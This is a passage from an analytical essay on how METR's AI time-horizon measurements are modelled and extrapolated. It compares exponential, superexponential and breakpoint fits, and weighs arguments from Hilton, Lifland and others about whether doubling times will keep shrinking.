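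Their second model is an item response model, which estimates the ability of each AI system and the difficulty of each task together. It lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and allows for similarities between related tasks. It also corrects for the tendency of repeated runs to end the same way. If runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs by one system on one task would be all passes or all failures, but the real share is 83%. Eight runs on one task therefore provide much less information than single runs on eight different tasks.

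Nguyen and Fithian compared their two models with the straight-line version by splitting the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitting each model on four groups and predicting the results on the fifth. Both of their models had better average scores on all 12 measures. The improvement came mostly from systems with horizons between two and 15 minutes. Some of these systems' new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new success curves are nearly the same.

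The reason is that difficulty barely rises between task lengths of two and 30 minutes. The best systems crossed this range between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes on version 1.1, and December 2024, when o1 had one of 39 minutes. Those are the years just before and during the apparent speed-up, so the next step is to estimate how much of it such an easy range could produce.

Suppose AI improves at a steady rate that normally doubles the time horizon every seven months, but doublings between two and 30 minutes are a quarter as hard as the others (a figure chosen only for illustration). That range contains 3.9 doublings, so AI crosses it in just under seven months instead of 27. The horizon doubles every seven or eight weeks within the range and every seven months after it. Someone who started measuring at 3.5 minutes and stopped 32 months later, about the time between GPT-4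 and Opus 4.5, would find an average doubling time of 4.6 months. That is not far from METR's 131 days (4.3 months) from 2023 on, even though AI in this example improved at a steady rate throughout.

The real data do not fit that story well. In the example, growth is fast at first and then slow, but the measured horizons kept growing quickly after leaving the flat stretch. They doubled every 3.7 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, all above 30 minutes. METR's straight-line formula also smooths out much of the effect. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of each system's ability, once rescaled, matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² of 0.996), and visibly more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart is therefore closer to a chart of ability than its label suggests, and steadily improving ability does not jump just because a range of tasks is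 easy.

Replacing METR's horizons with corrected ones would bring back the effect. For the same steady gain in ability, corrected horizons rise faster through 2023 and 2024 than afterwards.

The shape of the logistic curve matters less for the long-run trend. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 LessWrong post, pointed out that many other curves relating success to task length still give exponential growth in horizons.

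Nguyen and Fithian analysed tasks of up to about 30 hours, and they see no reason why the roughly straight relationship between length and difficulty should continue for longer tasks. Once AI systems reach that range, horizons will shoot up if difficulty levels off and stall if it climbs more steeply. METR's chart could therefore bend in either direction even if the pace of AI research doesn't change.

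### Does "exponential" depend on the vertical axis?

A more basic objection, which could apply even if the measurements were perfect, is that progress across the same series of AI systems can look explosive or steady depending on which number is plotted.

On a linear scale, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is 6.7 hours, more than the 5.3 hours gained in all the years before, so almost everything up to 2025 looks flat. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is 1.2 doublings out of more than 14 since GPT-2. A third option is an ability score from an item response model, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Such a score has no natural unit, and the distances between systems depend on the curve the model assumes between ability and success. All three scales put the systems in broadly the same order, but the relative sizes of the improvements differ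 between scales, and those sizes determine whether growth appears to be speeding up.

Suppose a system's ability x rises by the same amount every month, and the logarithm of its horizon is some function g(x). The doubling time is then inversely proportional to the slope of g. The horizon grows exponentially if g is a straight line and superexponentially if g gets steeper as x rises, even though ability rises at a constant rate in both cases. Superexponential growth in the horizon therefore doesn't prove that the underlying ability is accelerating.

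Kwa's note for METR explains what the scale is for, though it does not address this objection directly. A time horizon converts benchmark results into an intuitive comparison with people. It is measured in hours of human work, which have a meaning outside the test, unlike points on an ability index. Kwa cared most about the slope of the long-run trend and the date when it reaches one month of work (167 hours), which METR put at 2030. Neither requires equal steps on the chart to be equal steps in intelligence.

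This is a good answer for a forecaster who wants to know when AI will handle month-long tasks, because that question is about human time. But the forecaster still has to choose a scale. Extending a straight line on METR's chart assumes that future doublings will be as hard as past ones, while extending one on an ability index leaves open how ability will translate into hours. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's logarithms closely match their own ability estimates, which suggests that the choice makes little difference to the overall trend up to about 30 hours.

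For longer tasks, even "human time" becomes ambiguous. A month-long project usually involves working with other people, which METR's tasks do not. Kwa asks whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone, and concludes that METR's tasks don't determine which is right. Cotra reports a colleague's proposal to measure a long task by the calendar time a large team would need, because a team can split up a big project but not an hour of debugging.

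Measuring tasks by how long they take a team, rather than one person, would change the growth rate. Suppose a team needs 40 hours for a task that takes one person 50, and 160 hours for a task that takes one person 800. If AI progresses from the first task to the second in 16 months, its time horizon doubles every four months in personal time but every eight months in team time. If longer projects are easier to split up, the gap between the two measures keeps widening, and growth that is exponential in personal time can be subexponential in team time.

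## Fitting competing curves to past data

After choosing a scale, a forecaster can fit curves to the measured horizons and compare them. The result depends on which AI systems the forecaster includes, when the series starts, and how they score the curves. Analysts using the same METR data have disagreed about whether growth is accelerating partly because they made these choices differently.

### Choosing the systems and the years

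Most analysts fit the trend only to frontier systems, those that set a new record when they came out, because they want to forecast the best AI available. This leaves few data points. Of the 33 systems METR had measured on its original tasks by late 2025, 17 had set a record, as had 11 of the 14 it measured again for version 1.1. The series also has gaps. After a May 2026 update, METR still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent systems without a time horizon, and it warned against treating its chart as a complete record of the most capable systems.

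Keeping only record-setters can distort the series when each measurement may be off by a factor of two. A system that scores too high by luck enters the series and can keep out the next one, even if that one is slightly better. Companies also release systems more often now, which can look like faster progress. Epoch AI checked for such effects by preparing its data in four ways. One version kept the record-setters, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily series, either holding the best score flat until the next record or drawing a straight line between records. Epoch AI's main conclusions were the same in all four.

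The start date is harder to deal with. Before METR published its first trend, Kwa and colleagues fitted a trend to only tasks longer than a minute and systems from 2023 onwards. The horizon doubled about every six months, but about every three months when they kept only the systems from 2024. They did not trust an estimate that changed so much, so they wrote 66 tasks that take people between one and 30 seconds, to measure GPT-2 and its successors and extend the trend back to 2019.

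The longer line is steadier, but its early part relies on a different kind of task. GPT-3 passed none of the longer tasks, and GPT-3.5 passed about 1%. METR gave GPT-2 a zero on them without running it, because GPT-2 could not take in enough text to use the testing software. The first three points on the chart therefore come almost entirely from single-step questions, while later points depend mostly on longer programming problems. Kwa and colleagues noticed that success rates jump between the two kinds of task. This jump could bend the line around 2023 even if AI improved at a steady pace.

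Defining the horizon with a success rate that varies with task length can also change the trend. METR's 50% and 80% horizons, which use fixed rates, double at about the same speed. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, another reanalysis of METR's data, compares AI systems with the people METR timed, who also fail more often on longer tasks. It defines the horizon as the longest task length at which an AI system is more reliable than those people. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. A horizon defined this way grows faster as AI approaches human reliability, because the two success curves get closer together and the point where they cross moves rapidly towards longer tasks.

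### METR's reasons for a two-parameter curve

Kwa and colleagues fitted an exponential, which has only two parameters, a starting level and a slope. Its R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, was at least 0.96 in every version of the analysis. Hyperbolic curves and growth by a constant number of minutes fitted poorly. They argue that with only 12 frontier systems and such a good fit, extra parameters would be more likely to cause overfitting than to improve the forecast. An overfitted curve follows chance variation in the measurements and projects it into the future.

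The paper considered a double exponential, which includes the ordinary exponential as a special case and so always fits past data at least as well. A closer fit is therefore not enough to favor the double exponential. A fair comparison has to penalize its extra flexibility or test both curves on data not used to fit them.

METR has since found that a simpler model predicted best in a similar comparison for another part of its method. In March 2026, it compared about a dozen ways of drawing a system's success curve by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time and predicting the results on that family from the rest (METR, 2026). A logistic curve with the same steepness for every AI system predicted best. METR's standard method estimates a separate steepness for each system, which apparently added more noise than information.

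Analysts also have to measure the errors of competing curves on the same scale, which *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* did not do. When a reader fitted both of its curves to the horizons themselves, the exponential had a total squared error of 0.11 and the hyperbolic had one of 0.21.

A high R² is weaker evidence against a speed-up than it may seem. Suppose a horizon doubles every seven months for two years and then every four months for two more. A single straight line fitted to all four years still has an R² of 0.98, because the horizon grew so much that the line accounts for most of the variation.

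Kwa and colleagues left open whether the growth rate was constant, despite their R². They reported that o3 lay significantly above the long-run line (p = 0.006) and that growth in 2024 and early 2025 might be faster. But they had only seven frontier systems from those years, so they left a formal test for a change in slope to future work. In version 1.1, METR found that a straight line fit the points since 2019 slightly less well than before.

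### Four shapes that fit equally well

METR estimates a time horizon for each AI system and then fits a trend to those horizons. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that working in stages loses some information. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a February 2026 LessWrong post, instead uses one Bayesian item response model to estimate the systems' abilities, the tasks' difficulties and the trend together.

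Item response models come from educational testing, where they separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions in a particular exam. In the standard version,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability of the AI system, b is the difficulty of the task, and a is how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. The post adds two assumptions. Difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, plus a random amount for each task, so two one-hour tasks need not be equally hard. Ability follows a curve over release dates. If that curve is a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially, and if it bends upward, growth is superexponential.

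The post fitted four versions of the ability curve to the version 1.1 data, with GPT-5.2 added. The table shows when each version reaches each of two 50% horizons. The post took 125 years as the AI Futures Project's requirement for automating coding.

| Ability over time | Parameters | One month of work, average and 95% range | 125 years of work, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 |
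| Power law | 3 | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 |
| S-curve with a ceiling | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight-line and quadratic fits differ by ten months on when AI reaches a one-month horizon, and by two and a half years on when it reaches a 125-year horizon. Under the S-curve fit, AI almost never reaches a one-month horizon.

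The four versions are nearly tied on past data. The post scored them by leave-one-out prediction, estimating the probability each fitted model would give to each result if that result were missing from the data, then adding up the logarithms of those probabilities. The four scores are within about six points of each other. Version 1.1 has 14 systems and 228 tasks, or more than 3,000 pairs. Over that many pairs, a six-point difference means that the best version gave an average result a probability only about 0.2% higher than the worst did.

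This is a weak test of forecasting, however, because if GPT-5's result on one task is missing, its results on the other 227 still show roughly how capable it is, whatever the shape of the trend. The near-tie is good evidence that the four curves describe the past about equally well, but much weaker evidence about which would best predict the performance of a system released a year later.

The post also fitted a curve with a finite-time singularity, a date at which the time horizon becomes infinite. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, which is the set of probabilities the analyst assigns to possible values before using the data, and then updates those probabilities with the data. Here the probabilities for the singularity date hardly moved from the prior because the measurements contained almost no information about it, so the estimated date mostly reflects the analyst's starting assumption.

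The post found no support for subexponential growth under its power-law model, which can bend upward or downward but bent upward when fitted. However, the comparison left out an important alternative, a straight line with a breakpoint. If growth sped up once, a smooth curve would show that change as a continuous bend. The post says that a breakpoint around the release of o1 looked better by eye than a single straight line on METR's full chart, but its author did not fit one, at first for lack of the older data and later because the computation took too long.

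A METR researcher replied that data back to 2019 were available and that most of the four shapes would probably not fit them well. The researcher guessed that a straight line and a power law with a slight upward bend would fit the whole period best. The author then repeated the analysis with all of METR's systems. The scores were even closer, within about three points, but there was a kink where the systems older than Claude 3.5 Sonnet joined the newer ones, and no single smooth curve fit it well.

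Most of the other replies concerned the post's claim that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty is not the same as an 80% chance on a random task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the post gave a horizon of 21 minutes by the first definition and 48 seconds by the second, while METR had published about 15 minutes. METR's researchers replied that they fit their logistic curve to all the tasks at each length, easy and hard, so it already reflects much of this variation. The author conceded that the post had described METR's method wrongly.

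A statistician who does some work for METR had built a similar Bayesian model, and its 80% horizons for recent systems were about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the post had counted errors in METR's estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. That would make tasks of the same length seem to vary more in difficulty than they do, and so lower the estimated 80% horizon.

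This disagreement matters to a forecaster with a near-term target. In the post's results, using random tasks instead of average ones delays the predicted date of a one-month 80% horizon by 20 months on the straight line and 11 months on the quadratic. Switching from the quadratic to the straight line, with average tasks, delays it by 12 months. For a horizon of 125 years, the choice of curve matters more, with a difference of almost three years.

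### Testing curves on later systems

An April 2026 report by Epoch AI tested how well different curves forecast the performance of later systems. It used expanding-window cross-validation, which simulates forecasting from many past dates. For METR's horizons, Epoch AI fitted each of its eight curves to systems released up to January 2024 and measured how far the curves missed the later ones. It then added the next observation, refitted the curves, and repeated the process until the data ran out. A curve that had followed noise in the early points would miss the later ones.

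Epoch AI measured the errors for the next release and for periods of three, six, nine and 12 months after each cutoff. It chose six months as the main test before seeing the results, because longer periods would have left too few forecasts to score.

It ran the test on four measures of capability, with data from about 2023 onwards:

- The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score.
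- METR's 50% horizon, on a logarithmic scale, came from version 1.1.
- A mathematics index combined results from school competition problems up to the research-level FrontierMath benchmark.
- An index based on WeirdML V2 measured how well AI systems solve unusual machine learning problems.

On the first three measures, a single straight line fit worse than curves that allowed faster growth. The best fit overall was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit best and there was no sign of acceleration.

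Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML V2 differs because it gives systems only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not trained much for these conditions. The other three measures are mostly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can train on the results. But the WeirdML V2 data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a change.

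The exact ranking of the curves is uncertain. Epoch AI dropped single observations, or stretches covering 10% of the daily series, and checked whether another curve took first place. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best performers. For each measure, several accelerating curves performed well, so Epoch AI did not settle on a precise growth rate.

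I would trust this test more than leave-one-out scores for choosing a forecasting curve, but the winning pair of lines benefits from hindsight.

A forecaster in January 2024 could not have known that companies would soon release reasoning models, let alone where to start a second trend line for them. The label "reasoning models" also covers several changes that came within a few months of each other, including more use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and more computing power while models worked on an answer.

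The three measures that accelerated also do not amount to three independent confirmations, because they cover many of the same AI systems and similar kinds of work. Together, they are good evidence that growth was faster after reasoning models arrived than before. They are much weaker evidence on whether doubling times are still shrinking, and a six-month test cannot show which curve will be right in five years.

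### One corner or a continuous bend

A single breakpoint and a continuous bend can be almost impossible to tell apart in past data. In the invented series from earlier, the doubling time is seven months for two years and four months for the next two. The best-fitting quadratic stays within a quarter of a doubling of that series, or about 18% of the horizon, and METR's error bars are several times wider.

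With a breakpoint, the doubling time stays at four months, while on the quadratic it is already 3.4 months when the data end and keeps falling. One year after the data end, the quadratic gives a horizon twice as long as the breakpoint does. After two years it is between five and six times as long, and after five years about 1,500 times. A year of new measurements might not settle which curve is right, because a factor of two is within the usual error for a single system.

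A forecaster who prefers the breakpoint still has to consider whether there will be another. Several breakpoints, each leading to faster growth, would look like a continuous upward bend. Past data show only one clear breakpoint since 2019, which is almost no basis for estimating how often they occur.

Knowing what caused the speed-up would help forecasters choose between the curves. A one-time change in training methods suggests a breakpoint, whereas AI that increasingly speeds up its own development suggests a curve that keeps bending.

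Recent evidence suggests that AI is now speeding up its own development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by a multiple anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The estimate also covers only one company's recent progress, so it does not show that AI speeding up its own development caused the bend in public time horizons around 2024.

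### How much weight past points can bear

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the AI safety organisation ARC, argued after GPT-5's release in August 2025 that forecasters should give a superexponential fit to METR's horizons no more than about 5% weight. Hilton objected to measuring how quickly the trend had been speeding up and extending that acceleration into the future. Hilton still thought growth was fairly likely to become superexponential eventually, once AI speeds up AI research, and accepted that growth in the near future might be faster than in the recent past.

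Hilton's main reason was that the newest points all came from reasoning models. Companies had started training them with little computing power and could increase it very quickly. Once this training cost about as much as older methods, its computing power could grow only as fast as theirs, and the horizon trend should fall back towards its long-run rate. Another new technique could bring another burst, but the shape of one burst does not help predict when the next will come. The five-year trend, which may already include earlier bursts, is a better basis for that prediction.

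Hilton also gave a theoretical reason to expect exponential growth. An AI system learning tasks that are twice as long gets feedback half as often, so it should need about twice as much training compute. If training compute grows exponentially, horizons should too. Finally, many things affect a measured horizon, so its trend will sometimes speed up or slow down temporarily.

Hilton proposed using about as many years of past data as the forecast covers, instead of fitting a superexponential curve. A one-year forecast would use the last year's growth rate, and a five-year forecast would use the last five years'. On METR's original tasks, the doubling time since 2024 is 109 days, which implies roughly tenfold growth over one year. The long-run doubling time of 196 days implies about 640-fold growth over five years, whereas 109 days would imply more than 100,000-fold. Hilton describes each forecast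 as exponential, but together the forecasts imply that growth will slow.

The one-year version has been accurate so far. The doubling time of about 3.6 months reported in November 2026 is almost exactly 109 days. This is evidence against a rapid shortening of doubling times since 2025, but not against a gradual one. It does not yet test Hilton's expectation of a return to the slower long-run rate.

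One of the *AI 2027* forecasters replied that they mostly agreed with Hilton about the historical data. The forecaster considered the data slightly stronger evidence for superexponential growth than Hilton did, but thought the difference too small to argue over. The group had included a superexponential curve mainly for conceptual reasons, and current measurements provided little evidence for choosing between it and an exponential one.

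They disagreed about whether longer tasks keep requiring new skills. The forecaster found it very unintuitive that going from one million years of work to ten million would take as much effective compute as going from one hour to ten. In the forecaster's view, someone who can make steady progress for a million years already has the planning and error-correcting skills to continue. Hilton thought a ten-million-year project could be meaningfully harder than ten separate million-year projects, because someone has to combine ten very intricate pieces of work.

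Hilton compared the argument to expecting chess programs to improve faster and faster once they had mastered tactics, which did not happen. The forecaster replied that the chess ratings in Hilton's example, 3400 to 3500, are far above any human's, while the forecast concerns AI just reaching the level of top human experts. Neither position depends much on METR's data points.

Mathematics may offer better evidence. In a later post, Hilton wrote that AI's horizon in formal mathematics appeared to have grown faster than exponentially, and that strong support for this trend would be substantial evidence against the earlier argument. Hilton wanted a study that would compare AI only with people competent at each problem, account for the computing power used, and correct for the fact that people mostly hear about the problems AI solves.

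A commenter saw no clear acceleration in Epoch AI's mathematics scores, apart from a possible jump with GPT-6 Astra. The commenter also pointed out that errors in FrontierMath had hidden earlier progress, since GPT-5's score rose from 32% to 55% once the problems were corrected. Hilton replied that steady growth on Epoch AI's index would not rule out superexponential growth in horizons, because the index might rise in a straight line while the time humans needed for the same problems rose much faster.

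## Arguments that doublings get easier

Exponential growth fits past measurements about as well as superexponential growth does, so forecasters who expect superexponential growth rely mainly on arguments that long horizons should be easier to double than short ones. If these arguments are right, growth is inherently superexponential, meaning that doublings would get faster even if AI never helped with AI research.

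### AI with no finite horizon

The best-known argument starts from Kwa and colleagues' observation that an AI system able to match experts on every task would have an infinite horizon. Daniel Kokotajlo gives the example of a system that almost never fails at tasks that take a professional ten years but cannot yet do tasks that take 160 years. On an exponential trend, it would need four more doublings to do the longer tasks, or two years if each doubling takes six months. Kokotajlo finds that hard to believe, and expects AI to jump at some point from long tasks to tasks of any length.

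Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. The length of a task is the time it takes people, not the number of steps or some other measure of its difficulty.
2. Someone will eventually build an AI system that succeeds at least 80% of the time on tasks of every length that people can do.
3. Building it takes a finite amount of time and research.

If all three are true, the 80% horizon becomes infinite by some date. An exponential curve is finite on every date, so at some point growth must be faster than exponential.

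Lifland defends the first premise in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025. If task length means human time, an AI with an infinite horizon only has to be able to do what people can do. The idea sounds absurd to people who think of length as difficulty, because some tasks will be too hard for any AI. In chess, for example, the ratings of programs have climbed for decades and are still finite, but the thinking time a grandmaster would need to beat the best program became infinite once no amount of thinking was enough.

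For the second premise, Lifland considers three ways a very capable system's success rate might change as tasks get longer. It could rise, fall but level off above 80%, or fall below 80%. Only the last gives a finite horizon, and Lifland thinks it is the least likely of the three, though not negligible.

Part of Lifland's reasoning is a thought experiment about a human coder running at 100 times normal speed. Suppose an ordinary attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and the fast coder has time for 100 independent attempts and can recognize a success. The chance that at least one attempt works is 1 − (1 − p)^100, which is above 80% if p is above about 1.6%. At a million times normal speed, p only needs to be above about 1.6 in a million. But one coder's attempts are not independent, since a coder who misses the key idea once may miss it every time. And if p keeps falling as tasks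 get longer, it eventually drops below any fixed threshold.

Hilton objects that almost every complex system has some chance of error. A system that is 99% reliable on million-year tasks should be less reliable on ten-million-year tasks, even if the longer task is just ten of the shorter ones in a row. If failures are independent, its success rate would be 90% at ten million years and 50% at about 69 million, a very long but finite horizon. The *AI 2027* forecaster in that discussion called this the main reason to doubt an infinite horizon, but still found it "pretty crazy" that AI at the limits of intelligence would succeed only 0.00001% of the time at some length. The forecaster suspected that much of the decline in success rates comes from faulty tasks, since a longer task is more likely to contain an ambiguity or a bug that makes it unsolvable for anyone.

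The AI Futures Project had earlier written that AI might never reach an infinite horizon, because METR measures AI's absolute success rate, not whether it does better than people. People also fail more on longer tasks, so comparing AI with them can produce enormous horizons. The post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares METR's fitted success curve for a Claude model with the one for people. The result is equal to about 3.7 million years of full-time work. It comes from extending the fitted curves far beyond any task METR has measured, so it reflects how the horizon is defined more than what Claude can do.

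### What an infinite horizon would mean for a forecast

Even a sound argument for an infinite horizon may not help to date a milestone. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential*, a LessWrong post, objects that the argument assumes its conclusion. If exponential growth cannot lead to superintelligence, then either growth will speed up or current methods will not lead to superintelligence. The post calls the second conclusion more natural. It also suggests that a superintelligence might have a finite horizon of thousands, millions or billions of years.

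Exponential growth can also reach any finite horizon. A physicist who reads the AI Futures Project's blog estimated that a software engineer who works for 40 years and spends a quarter of that time programming does ten years of programming in a career. By this reasoning, AI that reliably does ten-year tasks is already superhuman. Going from a one-week horizon to ten years of work takes about nine doublings, or less than three years at the recent pace of 3.6 months each. If a ten-year horizon is enough to automate coding, AI will reach that point before its horizon becomes infinite, so the need to reach an infinite horizon eventually is no reason to forecast an earlier date for automated coding.

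The project replied with a simple model of why the horizon might shoot up anyway. Suppose performance on a task rises in a straight line with working time, from h0 at a rate h for a person and from a0 at a rate a for an AI system. The AI starts ahead but gains more slowly, so the person overtakes it at

t = (a0 − h0) / (h − a)

This crossing point is the AI's horizon. If the AI starts 10 points ahead and a person gains 1 point an hour, the horizon is 50 hours when the AI gains 0.8 points an hour and 100 hours when it gains 0.9. Another improvement of the same size, to 1 point an hour, makes the horizon infinite because the person never catches up.

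However, the model gives this result only if the AI closes the gap in learning speed completely. If each generation of AI only halves the gap, from 0.2 to 0.1 to 0.05, the horizon goes from 50 hours to 100 to 200, which is exponential growth. The physicist also doubted the straight lines, because AI success rates usually rise with the logarithm of computing power and then hit a ceiling, and people presumably have a ceiling too.

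The argument's biggest gap is that "eventually" gives no date. The three premises are compatible with a horizon that doubles every four months until the day before someone builds the system, then becomes infinite overnight. Lifland finds such a sudden change implausible. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, he predicts that the success curve will first get flatter, as AI systems improve most on the longest tasks.

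Time horizons could grow much faster if METR's logistic curve flattens. For a system that succeeds on 99% of one-minute tasks, a steepness (β) of 0.9 gives a 50% horizon of 2.7 hours. A β of 0.6 gives 35 hours, and a β of 0.3 gives 37 years of full-time work. The first 0.3 reduction in β multiplies the horizon by 13, and the second multiplies it by more than 2,000.

There is little sign of flattening so far, and Lifland said in the interview that it did not seem to be happening yet. When Hilton put METR's fits on this scale in 2025, the slope β was 0.71 for GPT-2 and 1.01 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the human curve was flatter, at 0.56. According to the post on Claude's 444-billion-minute horizon, a later Claude model's slope roughly matches the human one. But one model's slope is weak evidence, and METR's tests favored a single slope for all AI systems.

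Lifland told AXRP that setting the shape of the curve is one of the two biggest limitations of forecasting from time horizons. When asked whether someone with different intuitions could just as legitimately put the infinite horizon in 2045 as in 2027, Lifland said that relying on intuition in this way is unavoidable for now.

### Tasks too long to time

The unlimited-horizon argument also uses human completion times too long for anyone to measure, such as 160 years. Human time is already ambiguous for month-long projects, which people usually share. Kwa, in the note for METR, still calls the argument for an infinite horizon a good one. According to the LessWrong post on inherent superexponentiality, people rarely do even months of software work without outside feedback, so one person almost never works alone for ten years.

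Counting only people's successful attempts causes another problem. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gives the example of tasks that one person in 10,000 can do in an hour. An AI system that succeeds on 30% of them has a 50% horizon below one hour, although it is far more reliable than people are. Many tasks that take decades would probably have the same problem, because most people who attempt them fail.

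Lifland responds by imagining a person who is typical for the work and assuming that this person always finishes eventually, if necessary by trying every possible strategy. This makes the horizon well defined at any length, but only as a thought experiment. It also makes an infinite horizon harder to check, since the human times for the longest tasks would have to come from assumptions.

### Skills that carry over to longer tasks

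Another argument is that each doubling requires an AI system to learn fewer new skills than the last. Going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may require new technical knowledge and the ability to plan, test and debug. Going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems to require mostly the same skills. If so, AI that learns at a steady rate will complete each doubling faster than the last.

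Lifland describes long projects as a loop: a person breaks the project into parts, attempts one, and moves on if it works or tries again or revises the plan if it doesn't. Lifland calls the skills for running this loop, such as making plans, choosing promising directions and noticing mistakes, long-horizon agency. These skills help at many points in many kinds of task. Specialized knowledge helps with fewer tasks, so it has to be acquired piece by piece. Lifland therefore expects agency to improve more suddenly than knowledge, and long horizons depend more on agency.

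Superexponential growth makes the time horizon infinite only if AI has a finite number of skills left to learn. Suppose AI learns skills at a constant rate and the next doubling needs 100 new ones. If every doubling needs 100, growth is exponential. If each needs 10% fewer than the last, as in the 10% rule of *AI 2027*, all the doublings together need only 1,000 skills, and AI that has learned them can do tasks of any length. But if the nth doubling needs 100/n skills (100, 50, 33, 25 and so on), the doublings keep getting faster, yet the total number of skills has no limit and the horizon never becomes infinite. Kokotajlo expects AI to run out of missing skills, probably at tasks that take a few years.

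In the response to titotal, Lifland guesses that growth will become substantially superexponential at time horizons somewhere between weeks and months, because a four-month coding project involves much more planning and error correction than a one-month project. Lifland also estimated the relative difficulty of different doublings without first checking what the estimates implied for the model. By those estimates, the 10% rule speeds up growth too much at short horizons relative to long ones. The best public systems reached horizons of about a week only in late 2026, so a speedup that starts there would barely show in earlier data.

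If four-month projects need much more planning than one-month projects, however, the doublings in that range could be harder than earlier ones, because AI first has to become good at planning. Doublings get easier only if planning, once learned, carries over to longer projects. Lifland admitted on AXRP that the intuition is hard to state in a formally sound way.

Human experience may also be a poor guide to how skills carry over in AI. As *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* points out, employers often use a week-long work trial to choose people for jobs that last years, which works because people who do well for a week tend to do well for months. AI systems can already pass many work trials but can do far fewer of the jobs. They also do very well on short IQ tests, but their scores are a poor predictor of their economic usefulness, even though people's scores are related to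 career success.

The post's author still finds it plausible that growth is inherently superexponential. An AI that could do a week of real work might need only slight modifications to chain weeks together and do a year of it. But METR's day-long tasks look more like work trials than like a normal day at work, and the author expects the same of week-long tasks. By the time AI can do a week of real work, its measured horizon may be several months, so doublings would start to speed up later on METR's chart than the one-week mark.

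The author is more confident about AI research than about other work. AI companies move so fast that few of their projects can last much more than a year, and the author guesses that most take less than half a year. If so, the work would be easier to split into short tasks, and the relevant horizons could grow superexponentially inside AI companies even if they do not elsewhere.

### Failure rates and recovery from errors

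Skills improve by degrees, which a model of failure rates can represent. The simplest version, a constant-rate model, gives an AI system the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of a task. Toby Ord had suggested it as a starting point for METR's data, as Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, recalls. If the risk per hour is λ, the chance of completing a task of length t is

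p = e^(−λt)

Setting p to one half gives a 50% horizon of ln 2 / λ, so each halving of the failure rate λ doubles the horizon. For example, the horizon is 69 hours at a failure rate of 1% per hour and 139 hours at 0.5%.

If the failure rate falls by the same percentage each year, the time horizon grows only exponentially. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives a reason to expect this pattern. Failure rates typically fall as a power of training compute, C^(−α). If compute grows exponentially, as e^(gt), the failure rate falls as e^(−αgt) and the horizon rises as e^(αgt), which doubles every ln 2 / (αg). The horizon's growth looks explosive even though the failure rate is only shrinking towards zero. For superexponential growth, the failure rate would have to fall by a larger percentage each year than the year before.

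The constant-rate model does not quite match METR's measurements. It makes the 50% horizon 3.1 times the 80% horizon, whereas Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times. Hilton proposed an alternative in which a long task is hard mainly because it is more likely to contain one very hard step. If n is the AI's ability and t is the length of the task in suitable units, the chance of success is n / (n + t). The 50% horizon is then n and the 80% horizon is n / 4, which fits the measurements better. But the chance of success still falls toward zero as tasks get longer, and the horizon grows exponentially if n does.

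Both models leave out an important factor, AI's ability to recover from small errors, as Hilton notes of the constant-rate model. That ability has improved. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. More than a third of GPT-4's failures came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with only two of o1's. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early, compared with a quarter of GPT-4's, although o1 may have been failing at harder tasks.

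To include recovery, let e be the number of serious errors per hour and r the share that the system notices and repairs. Only the unrepaired errors are fatal, so

horizon = ln 2 / (e(1 − r))

With one error per hour, the horizon depends on r as follows.

| Share of errors repaired | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 hours |
| 60% | 1.7 hours |
| 70% | 2.3 hours |
| 80% | 3.5 hours |
| 90% | 6.9 hours |
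| 100% | Infinite |

If the share of its own errors that an AI repairs starts at 50% and rises by ten percentage points a year, its time horizon grows by 25% in the first year, 33% in the second, 50% in the third and 100% in the fourth. Steady progress in recovery then produces superexponential growth. If each generation instead halves the share of errors it fails to repair, recovery goes from 50% to 75% to 87.5%, and the horizon doubles each time. Better recovery therefore makes growth superexponential only if the unrepaired share shrinks by a growing percentage.

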